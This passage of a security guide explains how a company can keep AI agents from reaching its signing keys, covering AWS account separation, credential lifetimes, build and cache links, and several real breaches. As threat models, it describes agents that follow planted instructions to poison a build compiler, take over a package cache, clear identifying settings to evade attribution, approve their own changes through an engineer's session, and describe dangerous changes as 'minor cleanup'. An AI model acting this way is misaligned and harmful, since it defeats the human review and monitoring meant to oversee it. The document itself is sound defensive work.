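The documents are either JSON Web Tokens or X.509 certificates. A JSON Web Token is a signed text like the tokens GitHub gives its jobs. It lasts at most an hour, and anyone who copies it can usually use it. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, lasts 12 hours by default, though an administrator can shorten that to as little as one hour. To use a stolen certificate, a thief also needs the matching private key.

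A program can already ask the AWS Security Token Service for a signed token that proves its AWS identity to outside services, as AWS explains in its guide to federation. The preview adds names for individual programs and, according to 林, an organisation-wide issuer that administrators can manage centrally for many accounts.

KBY Technologies reported in *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) on 2 December that it could find no price, no general release date and no explanation of how the new identities relate to existing roles. Three days later 林 reported that the preview was free in AWS's commercial regions and that AWS had published a user guide. Neither article explains who may edit a template, whether a member account can refuse the organisation's issuer, or what happens to a certificate if its agent stops before the 12 hours are up. Larkfield needs those answers before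 it relies on the feature near its keys.

### An issuer that several accounts trust

The holder of a SPIFFE identity must exchange it for a role's credentials before accessing AWS resources. According to Teleport's *Configuring Workload Identity and AWS OIDC Federation*, the holder exchanges a token through OIDC federation, the method GitHub's jobs use, or a certificate through AWS's IAM Roles Anywhere service. Both methods use an ordinary role with an ordinary trust policy.

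An issuer shared by all accounts is therefore a common dependency only for the accounts that trust it. In those accounts, though, a false identity from the issuer can give an attacker access. Suppose Larkfield let its release program enter the keys account with an identity from the organisation's issuer. Anyone who could edit the templates could then describe an agent's container as the release program. The issuer would sign that identity, and the keys account could not distinguish the agent from the release program. An attacker who stole the issuer's signing key could forge the same identity without editing a template.

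Larkfield's keys account trusts no issuer, and its RCP already refuses every web token. Certificates need a separate rule because a role that accepts them trusts the Roles Anywhere service. The RCP on entry exempts AWS's own services, so it would probably let in a caller with a certificate. To prevent this, an SCP on the keys account denies `rolesanywhere:CreateTrustAnchor`. Roles Anywhere can't accept any caller without a trust anchor, which specifies the trusted certificate issuer.

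The build account needs the same care, because its release role leads to the keys account. If Larkfield ever accepts the shared issuer there, it has to protect the account that administers the issuer as strictly as the keys. It could also use a separate issuer for the release program. Issuers other than AWS are possible. For example, E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, has a private beta in which a sandbox receives a SPIFFE token addressed to AWS's token service.

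### Authorising what an agent acquires

An agent's identity describes the agent at startup, but the agent can gain new powers while it works, for example by starting a machine, opening an account with an online service or creating another agent. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to acquire something should not automatically include permission to use it.

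In the paper's example, a task may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and delivery are correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and internet access. A check on the purchase alone would approve it. In the paper's design, a broker quarantines each new resource, queries the provider to find out what it can actually do, and activates it only if that fits the task's limits. The agent gets a reference to the resource but never the raw credential, and the broker checks every later use.

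AWS has a narrower version of this check. To start a machine with a role attached, a caller needs permission to start machines and separate permission to pass that particular role. If AWS didn't check for the second permission, an agent could start a machine with a role more powerful than its own and collect that role's credentials from the machine's metadata service.

Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 60 constructed cases covering services, quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. The rules accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The cases used inert descriptions instead of real cloud resources, and the proofs assume that every acquisition and every protected action passes through the broker. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents found working tokens in a public dataset without going through any broker. Run-time authorisation is useful for resources an agent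 obtains through official channels. The account boundary also protects the keys when an agent obtains resources in other ways, as long as those resources have no access to the keys account.

### Precise identities in place of separate accounts

Many security teams follow a principle called zero trust, under which a service checks who is making each request and ignores where the request comes from. On that view, an agent without permission to sign is no danger to a key in the same account. A separate account for keys can therefore seem redundant if every agent has a verified identity and only the permissions its task requires.

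Precise agent identities protect a key in a shared account only if every permission in that account is right and stays right. AWS's toolkit produced a role that was far too broad, and giving the agent a precise identity would not have narrowed it. KBY Technologies says that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, regardless of the agent's identity. With separate accounts, a mistake in the agents' account is not enough to expose the key.

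Even AWS's stated aim would allow agents too much access to signing keys. KBY Technologies quotes AWS as promising each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". One of Larkfield's two key administrators is allowed to rewrite the policy on the release key, so an agent working for her under that rule could rewrite it too.

Identity checks can also rely on information the agent reveals about itself. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a tool that marks AWS requests from an engineer's laptop as coming from a person or an agent, so that AWS policies can treat the two differently even when they use the same role. Steele's tool recognises agents by the settings that products such as Claude Code leave for the programs they start. Steele warns that a malicious agent could clear those settings, and presents the tool as an operational aid rather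 than a security barrier.

AWS keeps adding finer controls. Steele mentions a new call, `sts:GetScopedCredentials`, for limiting what agents can reach, and *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) describes AWS Dogwood, which gives agents stateful authorisation, meaning decisions can take earlier actions into account. Larkfield has good uses for controls like these, because account separation can't keep a support agent away from a finance agent's files when both run in one account, or show which of 21 coding agents deleted something.

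### How much a short lifetime helps

Companies adopt short-lived credentials more readily than the rest of this advice, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of their value. In the November 2025 intrusion, the attacker needed eight minutes to get from the first stolen credentials, which were permanent, to administrator access. Suppose instead that a thief steals a temporary credential at a random moment in its lifetime, cannot renew it, and needs the same eight minutes.

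If a credential lasts *L* minutes, the thief has an average of *L*/2 minutes left to use it. The chance that at least eight minutes remain is (*L* − 8)/*L*.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance of at least 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 47% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 87% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 99% |

Shortening the credential's lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes cuts the thief's average time by 98%, but only roughly halves the chance of success. If another attacker needs four minutes, the chance with a 15-minute credential rises to 73%. A thief who takes the credential as soon as AWS issues it always has enough time, and so does an agent that stays on the machine and collects each replacement.

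Short lifetimes can also be hard to enforce. A role's maximum session length can't be set below one hour, according to aws-elixir's *AWS.STS*, which reproduces AWS's own text. A session lasts 15 minutes only if the caller asks for that, which is another reason to have Larkfield's launcher make the request. A thief who copies a one-hour identity token can also extend their access by exchanging it, just before it expires, for role credentials that last another hour, or up to 12 hours if the role allows it.

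A credential's permissions matter more than its lifetime. The eight-minute route to administrator access existed because the stolen credential allowed changes to a program that ran as an administrator. Larkfield's coding agents cannot change such a program, edit a policy or take on another role, so a thief with one of their credentials can only read and overwrite one task's files, even if the credential lasts 12 hours. A stolen credential for ReleaseSigner would be dangerous however briefly it lasted, because forging a release takes a single request.

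## Shared secrets and shared services that reconnect the accounts

A service that both the agents' side and the keys' side use, or a secret that exists on both sides, can connect two AWS accounts that have no trust relationship. AWS checks requests between accounts, but it does not check what a build program downloads from a package server or who else has a copy of a password.

Through such a link, an agent can write something that a program on the keys' side later runs, or read a secret that the keys' side left there. Sharing is harmless if neither is possible. For example, Larkfield's logs account receives records from every account, but no program on the keys' side acts on them and no agent can read them.

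Larkfield counts its build account as part of the keys' side because the release program in that account can request signatures. That makes the keys' side much larger than the keys account alone, and most of the links below lead to the build account.

### Build and deployment servers

A build server runs the code it receives, usually including tests that nobody has reviewed. If the same machine also builds releases, an agent needs only the right to propose a change:

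1. A coding agent follows planted instructions and proposes a change that includes a new test.
2. The build server runs the test, which replaces the machine's compiler with a modified copy.
3. A reviewer rejects the change, but the modified compiler stays on the machine.
4. The next day the machine builds a release from properly reviewed source code, and the compiler adds the attacker's code to it.
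5. The release program sends the digest to the signing service and receives a valid signature.

Every policy in the keys account has worked as intended. Another review of the release's source code would not find the attacker's code, because it is only in the finished program.

Larkfield runs its agents' tests in the code-agents account. Its release job runs on a fresh machine that GitHub creates for the job and then deletes. A company that connects its own machines to GitHub has to set this up itself, because those machines keep their files from one job to the next by default. Many build systems also cache files between jobs to save time, which can carry a modified tool onto a fresh machine, so Larkfield turns caching off for releases.

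A deployment server is a more direct link, because it has permission to change programs in the accounts it deploys to. If one server installed both Larkfield's agents and its signing service, an agent that took over the server could install a signing service that approves everything. Larkfield's central deployment tool does not deploy to the keys account. The two key administrators install the signing service themselves a few times a year, which adds little work.

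To find links of this kind, a reviewer can work backwards from the signing service, identifying which roles can change its code, which machines use those roles, and who can start a job on those machines. The reviewer then does the same for the release program.

### Package caches and container registries

Builds download most of their code, often from a package cache or from a container registry, which stores container images. In July 2026, agents got OpenAI's package cache to store their own image under a trusted image's name. This kind of substitution works because an image's name is only a label, which somebody can move to a different image. A build file can ask for an image by label or by digest:

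```
FROM registry.larkfield.example/build-base:stable
FROM registry.larkfield.example/build-base@sha256:<digest>
```

The first line fetches whichever image is labeled "stable" at that moment. The second accepts only an image whose contents match the digest, so the build fails if the image has been substituted. Package managers can do the same with a lock file, which records the digest of every package.

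A digest reveals whether a package was substituted after it was chosen, but not whether it was malicious to begin with. A coding agent can propose a malicious package along with its correct digest, and the check will pass. Lock files can run to thousands of lines, and reviewers tend to skip them. Larkfield has a person approve each new package by name. It also waits a week before using a new version of an existing package, which gives others time to discover malware in it.

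Many packages run a script when a build installs them, and the script can use any credentials it finds, so Larkfield splits its release into two jobs. The first installs packages and compiles the program, without permission to request an identity token from GitHub. The second receives the finished file, computes its digest and requests the signature. A malicious script could still corrupt that one release, but it could not assume the release role and get other files signed.

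The agents and the release builds also need separate caches. Limiting agents to downloading from a shared cache is not enough, because OpenAI's agents took over a cache with a credential meant for downloading. An agent that controls a shared cache can also collect the passwords of every program that logs in to it.

Somebody has to maintain a second cache, and a neglected server may be easier to break into than a shared one that gets regular updates. A small company can avoid the second server by storing the packages its releases need in the source repository, where each change goes through review. This makes the repository larger and updates slower.

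### Deployment templates and state files

Many companies build their cloud from templates with a tool such as Terraform, which records what it has built in a state file. Anyone who can read that file may find passwords in it as plain text. If a template generates a key pair without using a key service, the state file also contains the private key.

Write access to a Terraform state file is at least as dangerous as read access. An agent could add an entry for a made-up resource that needs a plugin the agent has chosen. Terraform may then download the plugin and run it with the deployment's permissions, even though nobody has changed a template. Companies often keep the state files for all their accounts in one storage bucket, so an agent with access to that bucket for ordinary work may also have access to the key account's file.

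Larkfield keeps the state file for its keys account inside that account. KMS creates the keys, so the file contains their identifiers but no private keys. The templates and the signing service's source code are in a repository that agents cannot write to. People write that code themselves, which is practical because there is little of it.

A company that already has a shared bucket should search every version of every state file for private keys and passwords. It has to replace any secret it finds, because deleting the secret from the current file leaves the earlier copies, and somebody may have read them.

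### Copied secrets

*From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data* (Stevens, 2026) gives a composite example from Google Cloud, where a program can identify itself with a key file. A data team's old key file sits on a shared drive, and another copy is in a backup of a former contractor's laptop. The company has since blocked the creation of new key files, but the old one still works.

Stevens's consultancy tested Google's block on creating keys in October 2026. With the block on, Google refused to create a new key, but an existing key still obtained a fresh access token. Google's limit on key lifetimes also applies only to keys that a company creates after setting the limit. Google turns on the older form of the block by default for organisations created since 3 May 2024, so older organisations are most at risk.

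Google Cloud does not record when someone copies a key file. BigQuery, the data service in the example, deletes its records of what someone read with the key after 30 days by default, so a company that discovers a leak later may be unable to tell what it lost. Stevens recommends exporting a list of all such keys, finding those without an expiry date and checking when each was last used.

AWS's equivalent is a user's permanent access key. AWS can produce a report for each account that lists these keys and when each was last used. Larkfield's keys account should have no such keys. In other accounts, Larkfield disables an unused key for a month before deleting it, in case a quarterly job still needs it.

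Some secrets are easy to overlook because they don't look like passwords. Microsoft (2023) disclosed that an employee contributing to open-source AI models had shared a storage link in a public GitHub repository. The link contained a token that gave too much access to an internal storage account.

KMS can also copy a key to other regions if its owner created it as a multi-region key, and each copy has its own key policy. Steele signs login tokens with a multi-region key so that sign-in keeps working if a whole AWS region fails. If Larkfield did the same with its login key, the RCP on the keys account would cover every copy, but a reviewer would have to read the key policy in each region.

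### Credentials that agents share with other programs

People can also give an agent a credential that another program already uses, because that is quicker than creating a new one. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a Postman survey that asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives how they handle agents. Postman sells tools for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other.

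| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Have not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents | About 40% |
| Let agents use the same credentials as any other API client | About 30% |
| The same, at companies that design the API before the software around it ("API-first") | 43.2% |
| The same, at companies that are not API-first at all | 23.0% |
| Have a process for retiring an agent | 9% |

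The API-first companies are better organised in most respects, and more of them give every agent its own identity. They also run many more agents, which may be why more of them share credentials. Postman warns that the survey shows only correlation, and that executives and directors are over-represented in the API-first group and may not know what their teams do day to day.

Postman has a commercial interest in the subject, and Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, promotes the company's product for controlling agents' access to APIs. The survey also covers APIs in general, so it cannot be used to tell how many of the shared credentials lead to a signing key. Even so, sharing is common enough that a company should assume it happens until it has checked.

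If one of Larkfield's agents used the release program's credential, the signing service could not tell the two apart, and Larkfield could not cut off the agent without also stopping releases. The logs can reveal this sharing, since they will show the credential in use from two networks or at times when the release program isn't running. The fix is to give the agent its own new identity and replace the old credential, because the agent may have kept a copy.

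### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 related personal accounts. It got in with login tokens it had forged using a Microsoft signing key. The group, which investigators link to Chinese espionage, took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents.

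Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large outage linked to the process. No system warned anyone about the key's age. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but Microsoft's business email service did not check which kind of key had signed a token, so the attackers could open essentially any mailbox in that service.

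Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) offered an explanation of how the attackers got the signing key. The signing system ran on an isolated network with strict access controls. When it crashed in April 2021, the crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, and the attackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment.

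Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key, though people still cite that explanation as an example of a routine process undoing a careful separation. The Board reports that Microsoft realised its mistake soon after publishing and acknowledged it to the Board in November 2023. Microsoft published a correction only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and that the attackers reached it through the engineer's account. The Board concludes that Microsoft does not know how or when the attackers got the key, even after investigating 46 hypotheses.

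The engineer's account may have been another kind of link. Microsoft bought the engineer's employer in 2020 and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device joined its network. The attackers captured a login token and used it to gain access as the engineer. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key.

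The case is therefore weak evidence about crash dumps in particular, but strong evidence that a company can lose a key from an isolated environment and be unable to find out how, partly because it no longer has the logs. A company has to limit the damage from links it doesn't know about, as well as cut the ones it does. The Board points out that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.

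KMS replaces some encryption keys automatically but not signing keys, so Larkfield replaces its login key by hand every 90 days. The payroll application stops accepting the old key once the last token signed with it has expired. Otherwise, a thief could go on using the old key.

### Logs, backups and crash dumps

When a program signs with a private key held in KMS, its crash dumps can contain its temporary credentials but not the key. Someone who obtained a dump from Larkfield's signing service could sign until those credentials expired. Larkfield keeps the service's dumps inside the keys account and deletes them after a week.

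Backups also carry secrets out of an account. A company's backup tool often copies machines from every account into a central one, where anyone who can restore a backup can read its files. Larkfield leaves the keys account out of its central backups, since KMS stores the keys and the administrators can reinstall the signing service from its source code.

Agents add a new way for secrets to get into logs. According to Allam, when an agent reads a settings file to fix a problem, any secret in the file enters the agent's context, goes to the company that runs the model and ends up in the session's logs. Those logs then hold secrets from many systems, and may be open to every engineer who wants to see what the agents did.

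If Larkfield gave a support agent access to the central logs to investigate customers' errors, the agent could also read anything that a program on the keys' side had logged by mistake. Software that searches logs for secrets helps, but it misses some, and Microsoft mentioned limitations in its own scanning tools in its correction. Larkfield would instead copy the payroll application's error records to a separate place for the agent.

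### Private networks

An overlay network is software that connects machines in different places into one private network. A new machine joins by presenting an enrolment key, such as the one agents stole from Hugging Face.

AWS's policies on accounts and roles do not control who joins such a network. An agent that joins still needs permission to use a key in KMS. A rented hardware module is at greater risk because it requires only a password from callers on its network. The agent may also be able to reach an administrator's laptop, or a signing service that accepts requests from any internal address.

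Larkfield keeps the machines in its keys account and the key administrators' laptops off the company's overlay network. For the other accounts, it uses enrolment keys that expire and work only once. It also compares the list of enrolled devices with its known machines. Any device that doesn't match needs to be explained the same day, though it may be harmless.

### Password resets

Anyone who can reset a person's password may be able to sign in as that person. Larkfield already keeps the root email address of its keys account away from the mailbox that its support agents read. Password resets create the same weakness at GitHub, the sign-on provider and Larkfield's domain registrar.

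A domain's DNS records determine which server receives its email, so an agent that can edit them can redirect password reset links to a server it controls, even without access to the mailbox. Companies give agents this access because changing DNS records is a tedious part of launching a website. Larkfield uses a separate domain for the email addresses of its root accounts, and neither agents nor deployment tools can change that domain's DNS records.

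A second factor, such as a hardware token, stops someone who has only the reset link, unless the helpdesk can replace that factor too. If Larkfield let an agent handle requests such as "I lost my phone", a stranger might persuade it to enrol a new phone for an engineer who approves release code.

Larkfield looks for these links with an exercise on paper. It lists the two key administrators, the two people with emergency access and everyone who can approve release code, and works out how each would get back into their account after losing both password and phone. If an agent could complete or approve any step, Larkfield changes that step. A colleague who knows the person has to confirm the recovery request in person or on a video call.

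### Agents on engineers' laptops

An agent running on an engineer's laptop inherits her credentials, including those of any session she has open. AWS's command-line tool, for instance, keeps temporary credentials in files in her home folder. If she has signed in to the keys account as an administrator, the agent can act as that administrator until the credentials expire, even after she has closed the window. This connects the agent to the keys account, and multi-factor login does not prevent it because she has already completed the login.

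This is why Larkfield's key administrators use separate laptops. The rule has to cover every program that contains an agent, including code editors and browsers, which may gain one in an update. A written rule is weak on its own, so the laptops can install only software from a short list.

Larkfield's other laptop agents pose a less obvious problem. The engineers who use them can sign in only to the code-agents account, so no AWS session on those laptops leads to a key. But the engineers are also signed in to GitHub, where a person has to approve each change to the release code. GitHub does not let the author of a change approve it. But if the agent proposes a change under its own identity, it can approve the change through the engineer's session. The agent can then change the release code without the human review that was meant to stand between it and the release key.

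Larkfield does not let the three engineers with laptop agents approve changes to release code. A company where every engineer uses such an agent cannot use this rule, but it can move the agents into cloud containers with no access to anyone's sessions, or have reviewers approve changes from a separate device.

### Marking agent activity in the logs

A new AWS feature makes it easier to tell which requests came from an agent on a laptop. It extends trusted identity propagation, which passes on the identity of the employee behind a request. In the earlier version (AWS, 2024), CloudTrail recorded the employee's user ID. Since late 2026, a company's own sign-on system can add other facts, which CloudTrail records and AWS policies can check.

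Steele's tool for telling agents from engineers is a demonstration of this for Apple computers. It works as follows:

1. The engineer or her agent runs an AWS command, which starts a small program that fetches credentials.
2. The program looks for the settings that reveal an agent. These can identify both the agent and the conversation it is working on.
3. The program sends its finding to the company's sign-on system. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest lets the sign-on system verify that the message came from an unmodified copy of the program.
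4. The sign-on system issues a signed token with these facts in it, and AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials.
5. CloudTrail records the employee, the agent, the conversation and the laptop's serial number.

The third step is the main advance, because without it an agent could replace the program with one that always reports a human. The program also encrypts the credentials it saves, so an agent cannot simply read the ones the engineer obtained earlier. The second step is still the weak point, because if a malicious agent clears its settings before making a request, CloudTrail records the request as the engineer's. An investigator who trusts the record would then wrongly blame the engineer.

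If an agent used an administrator's session to sign a malicious release, an accurate log entry would help Larkfield find the cause, but the signature would remain valid. A policy that refuses marked sessions would stop an agent that makes no attempt to hide, so it would prevent most accidents. Larkfield could use such a policy in its code-agents account to keep laptop agents from deleting storage, but should not rely on it to protect a signing key.

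The demonstration also creates another signing key, held in KMS, which the sign-on system uses to sign its tokens. Anyone who can use that key can pose as any employee, with or without an agent. If Larkfield adopted the design, this key would belong in the keys account with the other three. Steele's code is not ready for Larkfield to use, because an AI system wrote all of it and Steele has not reviewed it closely.

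### A checklist for shared links

Reused credentials come first because Postman's survey shows they are common. There are no comparable figures for the other links, so the list orders them roughly by how many steps each takes to reach a signature, fewest first.

| A link exists if | Where to look | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a credential that another program also uses | Agents' settings; logs that show one credential on two networks | Create an identity for the agent and replace the old credential |
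| An agent runs on a computer whose user can administer keys or approve release code | Software lists for those people's computers | Use a separate device, or move the agent to a container |
| A server that runs agents' code can change the signing service or the release program | Roles that can change either program, and the machines that use them | Deploy these programs from a separate server or by hand |
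| Agents' tests and release builds run on the same machine or share saved files | Build server settings | Use a fresh machine for each release, with no saved files |
| Release builds or the signing service use a cache or registry that agents can reach | Download addresses in build files | Use a separate cache, and request images and packages by digest |
| Agents can write to the key account's templates or state file | Permissions on the repository and the storage bucket | Move both to places that agents cannot write to |
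| A private key or permanent access key exists as a file | Shared drives, state files, backups, crash dumps and agents' session logs | Replace the key, then delete the copies |
| An agent could complete or redirect a password reset for someone with access | Mailboxes, DNS permissions and helpdesk procedures | Use a separate domain, and confirm resets in person |
| An agent's machine could join a network that includes the signing service | The overlay's device list and enrolment keys | Take the signing service off the network |

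## Getting agents' work signed without giving them the key

Larkfield's coding agents write much of its software and its finance agents prepare its payments, and this work has to be signed. An engineer could reasonably object that agents therefore can't be kept away from the keys, or that the separation will be abandoned at the first urgent release.

An agent's work can be signed without giving the agent permission to use the key. The keys account can receive a release as data, and a program that the agent cannot change can decide whether to sign it. The harder problem is preventing this program, or the people whose advice it uses, from approving something that should not be signed.

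### Stolen keys and wrongful signatures

A thief who copies a key can sign anything, on any machine, until everyone stops trusting the key. A wrongful signature is a valid signature on something the key's owner never meant to approve. An attacker can get one without copying the key, but has to deceive or take over an authorized requester.

Keeping the keys in KMS, in a separate account, stops an agent from copying a key or using it directly, but wrongful signatures are still possible because Larkfield lets its release program request signatures.

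Attackers used this weakness against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update* (2026) puts the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, including some $2.85 billion later frozen or intercepted. Its first findings were that the attacker probably got from an engineer's laptop into a service container and submitted withdrawals from there. Binance had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

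### How Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction

Human approval is the obvious remedy, but Bybit, another exchange, already had it. On 21 February 2025 it lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that needed three people's signatures. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) names the country behind the theft. Bybit's staff proposed and approved transactions through a web page run by Safe, a wallet provider, and the attackers went after the page:

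1. They compromised the laptop of a Safe developer. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that they hijacked the developer's AWS session tokens, which got them past multi-factor authentication.
2. On 19 February they changed a script that Safe's page loaded from an AWS storage bucket, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.
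3. The script behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, it sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signing, then put the original details back on the page.
4. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It transferred no money. It replaced the code that controlled the wallet with their own code, which let them empty it.

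The attackers removed the script two minutes after the theft. All three signatures were genuine, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation says the forensic review found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or the page's source code.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) tries to reconstruct what the signers saw. The web page probably showed the transfer they intended, but their wallets received the real transaction as data that few people could read. The most important difference was an operation code of 1 instead of 0, which lets outside code run with the wallet's own powers. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with operation code 1 on 14 January, so even an attentive signer might have let it pass.

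Requiring three signers added little protection because all three relied on the same page. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) likewise faults Bybit for too little independent verification before approval. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. Such a program might have done better than the signers, since a rule such as "this wallet only makes transfers" would have caught this transaction. The check has to come before signing because anyone holding the three signatures could submit the transaction.

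### From an agent's proposal to a signed release

Larkfield's signing service combines a program's checks with human approval. A release goes through these steps:

1. A coding agent leaves a candidate in its own account, consisting of a test build and the source change behind it, and proposes the change on GitHub.
2. An engineer reviews the source and merges it.
3. The release job builds the program again from the merged source. It stores the result in the build account, under a file name that is the file's digest, together with a signed statement of how it made the file.
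4. The release program sends the digest to the signing service.
5. The signing service fetches the file with that name, computes the digest itself and stops if the two differ.
6. It checks the signed statement and Larkfield's own rules. For example, the version number must be higher than the last one.
7. It shows the approvers what they are about to approve and waits for their answers.
8. KMS signs the digest. The service records the signature in a public log and puts the release in a download bucket in the keys account, which holds nothing secret.

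The agent's test build never leaves the agent's account. If Larkfield shipped it, an agent could propose harmless source code but supply a malicious program, and the engineer who reviewed the source would not know.

The fifth step follows a rule from *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026), which presents a signing process designed in response to the Binance theft. The signer computes the digest from bytes it has checked and never accepts an unexplained digest from the program making the request.

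### Why the signing service fetches the file

Larkfield could instead let agents call the signing service and upload their work. The keys account would then need a policy that gives the agents' accounts access, and somebody would have to keep that exception narrow for years. The service would also have to accept whatever agents sent, whenever they sent it.

Fetching reverses the direction of the permission. This policy is on the release bucket in the build account:

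```json
{
  "Sid": "SigningServiceReads",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-releases/candidates/*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::400000000001:role/ReleaseFetcher"}
}
```

ReleaseFetcher is a new role in the keys account. Its identity policy allows the same operation, since AWS requires both accounts to allow cross-account access. The service needs no other cross-account read permission. It gets the exact file name from the digest, so it doesn't have to list the bucket. Larkfield uses S3's default encryption because, if it encrypted the bucket with its own KMS key, the service would also need permission to decrypt.

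If an engineer loosens this policy by mistake, strangers may be able to read unreleased software. That would be embarrassing, but it would not let them get a signature. The same mistake in a policy that lets callers into the keys account might let them get one.

The release program still calls the service from the build account. It sends a 64-character digest, and the service rejects anything longer, shorter or in another format. Agents cannot send the service any message, including a digest.

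### Treating the fetched file as hostile

Agents got into Hugging Face through datasets that its machines processed, and an attacker could get into Larkfield's signing service the same way. The file the service fetches contains code that agents wrote, and an attacker may have built the file to exploit whatever program opens it.

So the service opens as little as possible. The part that fetches files runs as ReleaseFetcher, which has no permission to sign. It refuses files above a fixed size, computes the digest and copies the bytes without unpacking or running them. If Larkfield wants a malware scan, the scanner runs on a disposable machine with no cloud credentials.

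A separate part, running as ReleaseSigner, does the signing and never touches the release file. It checks the signature on the short statement before reading the contents, then signs only the digest listed there. An attacker who took over the fetching part could falsely report that a file matched, but the signing part would still sign only the digest of the file that the release job built.

An agent can mislead approvers by describing a dangerous change as "minor cleanup", so the approval page shows the changed code and any new packages but leaves out the agent's summary.

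### Build provenance

The signed statement in the third step is called provenance. It records which source code went into a file, which build system made the file and what instructions that system followed. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades builds on three levels:

| SLSA build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance statement exists |
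| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the statement |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the statement's signing key away from the build steps |

GitHub can issue these statements for its jobs. They meet level 2 by default and can meet level 3 if the company puts its build steps in a shared workflow separate from the code being built.

As with GitHub's identity tokens, the signing service has to verify the statement's signature and also check that the repository, branch and workflow in it match the ones Larkfield expects.

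Provenance also doesn't show whether the source code is safe. If an engineer merges a hidden flaw, the statement accurately records that the program came from the merged code. SLSA version 1.2 added levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree on each change. When an agent writes a change and one engineer reviews it, only one person has agreed, so Larkfield would need a second reviewer to meet that level.

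The other weakness is the build system, since an attacker who controls it can produce a false statement. Larkfield could build each release on two unrelated systems and require identical digests. Builds often include the time or depend on the order of files, so Larkfield would have to remove every such difference. Comparing digests also wouldn't expose a malicious package that both systems downloaded.

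### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries and makes any removal detectable. The open-source project Sigstore runs one called Rekor for software signatures. A transparency log arranges its entries in a tree of digests, where each digest covers the two below it and the top one covers everything. Proving that a release is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* digests, or 30 for a billion entries. Changing an old entry would change the top digest, so anyone who had kept a copy of the earlier top digest could detect the change.

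The log becomes useful when Larkfield's update program refuses any release without proof that its signature is in the log. An attacker who obtains a wrongful signature then has to publish it there before customers' computers will install the file. Larkfield checks new entries under its key against its own list of approved releases and raises an alarm if an entry isn't on the list. The log also records when each entry was added, which a signature alone doesn't show.

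But a log accepts malware like any other file, and the alarm comes only after the file is signed. Customers who update within minutes may install it before anyone at Larkfield reacts. The update program could wait six hours after the logged time, which would give staff a chance to respond but would also delay urgent security fixes by six hours. An attacker who hid malicious code in an approved release would not set off the alarm.

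GitHub keeps provenance for private repositories out of the public log, so Larkfield's signing service submits its own entries. These reveal the time and digest of each release, but none of the source code.

### Choosing an approval rule

The signing service can sign whatever passes its checks, or wait for one or more people to approve. In threshold signing, several signers each hold a share of the key. A set number of them, say two of three, can together produce an ordinary signature without assembling the key, but no signer can produce one alone.

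| Rule | Delay | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Seconds | Writing and maintaining the checks | Anything that passes gets signed, at any hour and in any number |
| One approver | Until one person answers | Review time | One tired, deceived or dishonest person is enough |
| Two approvers | Until the slower person answers | Twice the review time | Both trust the same false page, or an attacker takes over the service and skips the count |
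| Threshold signing, two of three | Until two signers answer | Twice the review time, plus three signers to run | The signers trust the same false request, or two shares are lost |

Threshold signing prevents any single service from skipping the approvals. However, Syed and colleagues note that a group of signers can still endorse a malicious request if every member relies on one compromised approval service. They therefore require every group able to sign to include at least one honest signer who checks independently. When any two of three signers can sign, that condition fails as soon as two are compromised.

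KMS can't split a key in this way, so Larkfield would have to run its own signers. It would be cheaper to keep two ordinary keys in two accounts with different administrators and have the update program require a signature from each.

Larkfield signs two or three releases a week, and any of the four rules could work at that pace. Suppose its agents raise the pace to 200 candidates a day, of which 5 are releases. A proper check takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer can spend six hours a day checking.

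| Rule | Review time for all 200 | Review time for the 5 releases |
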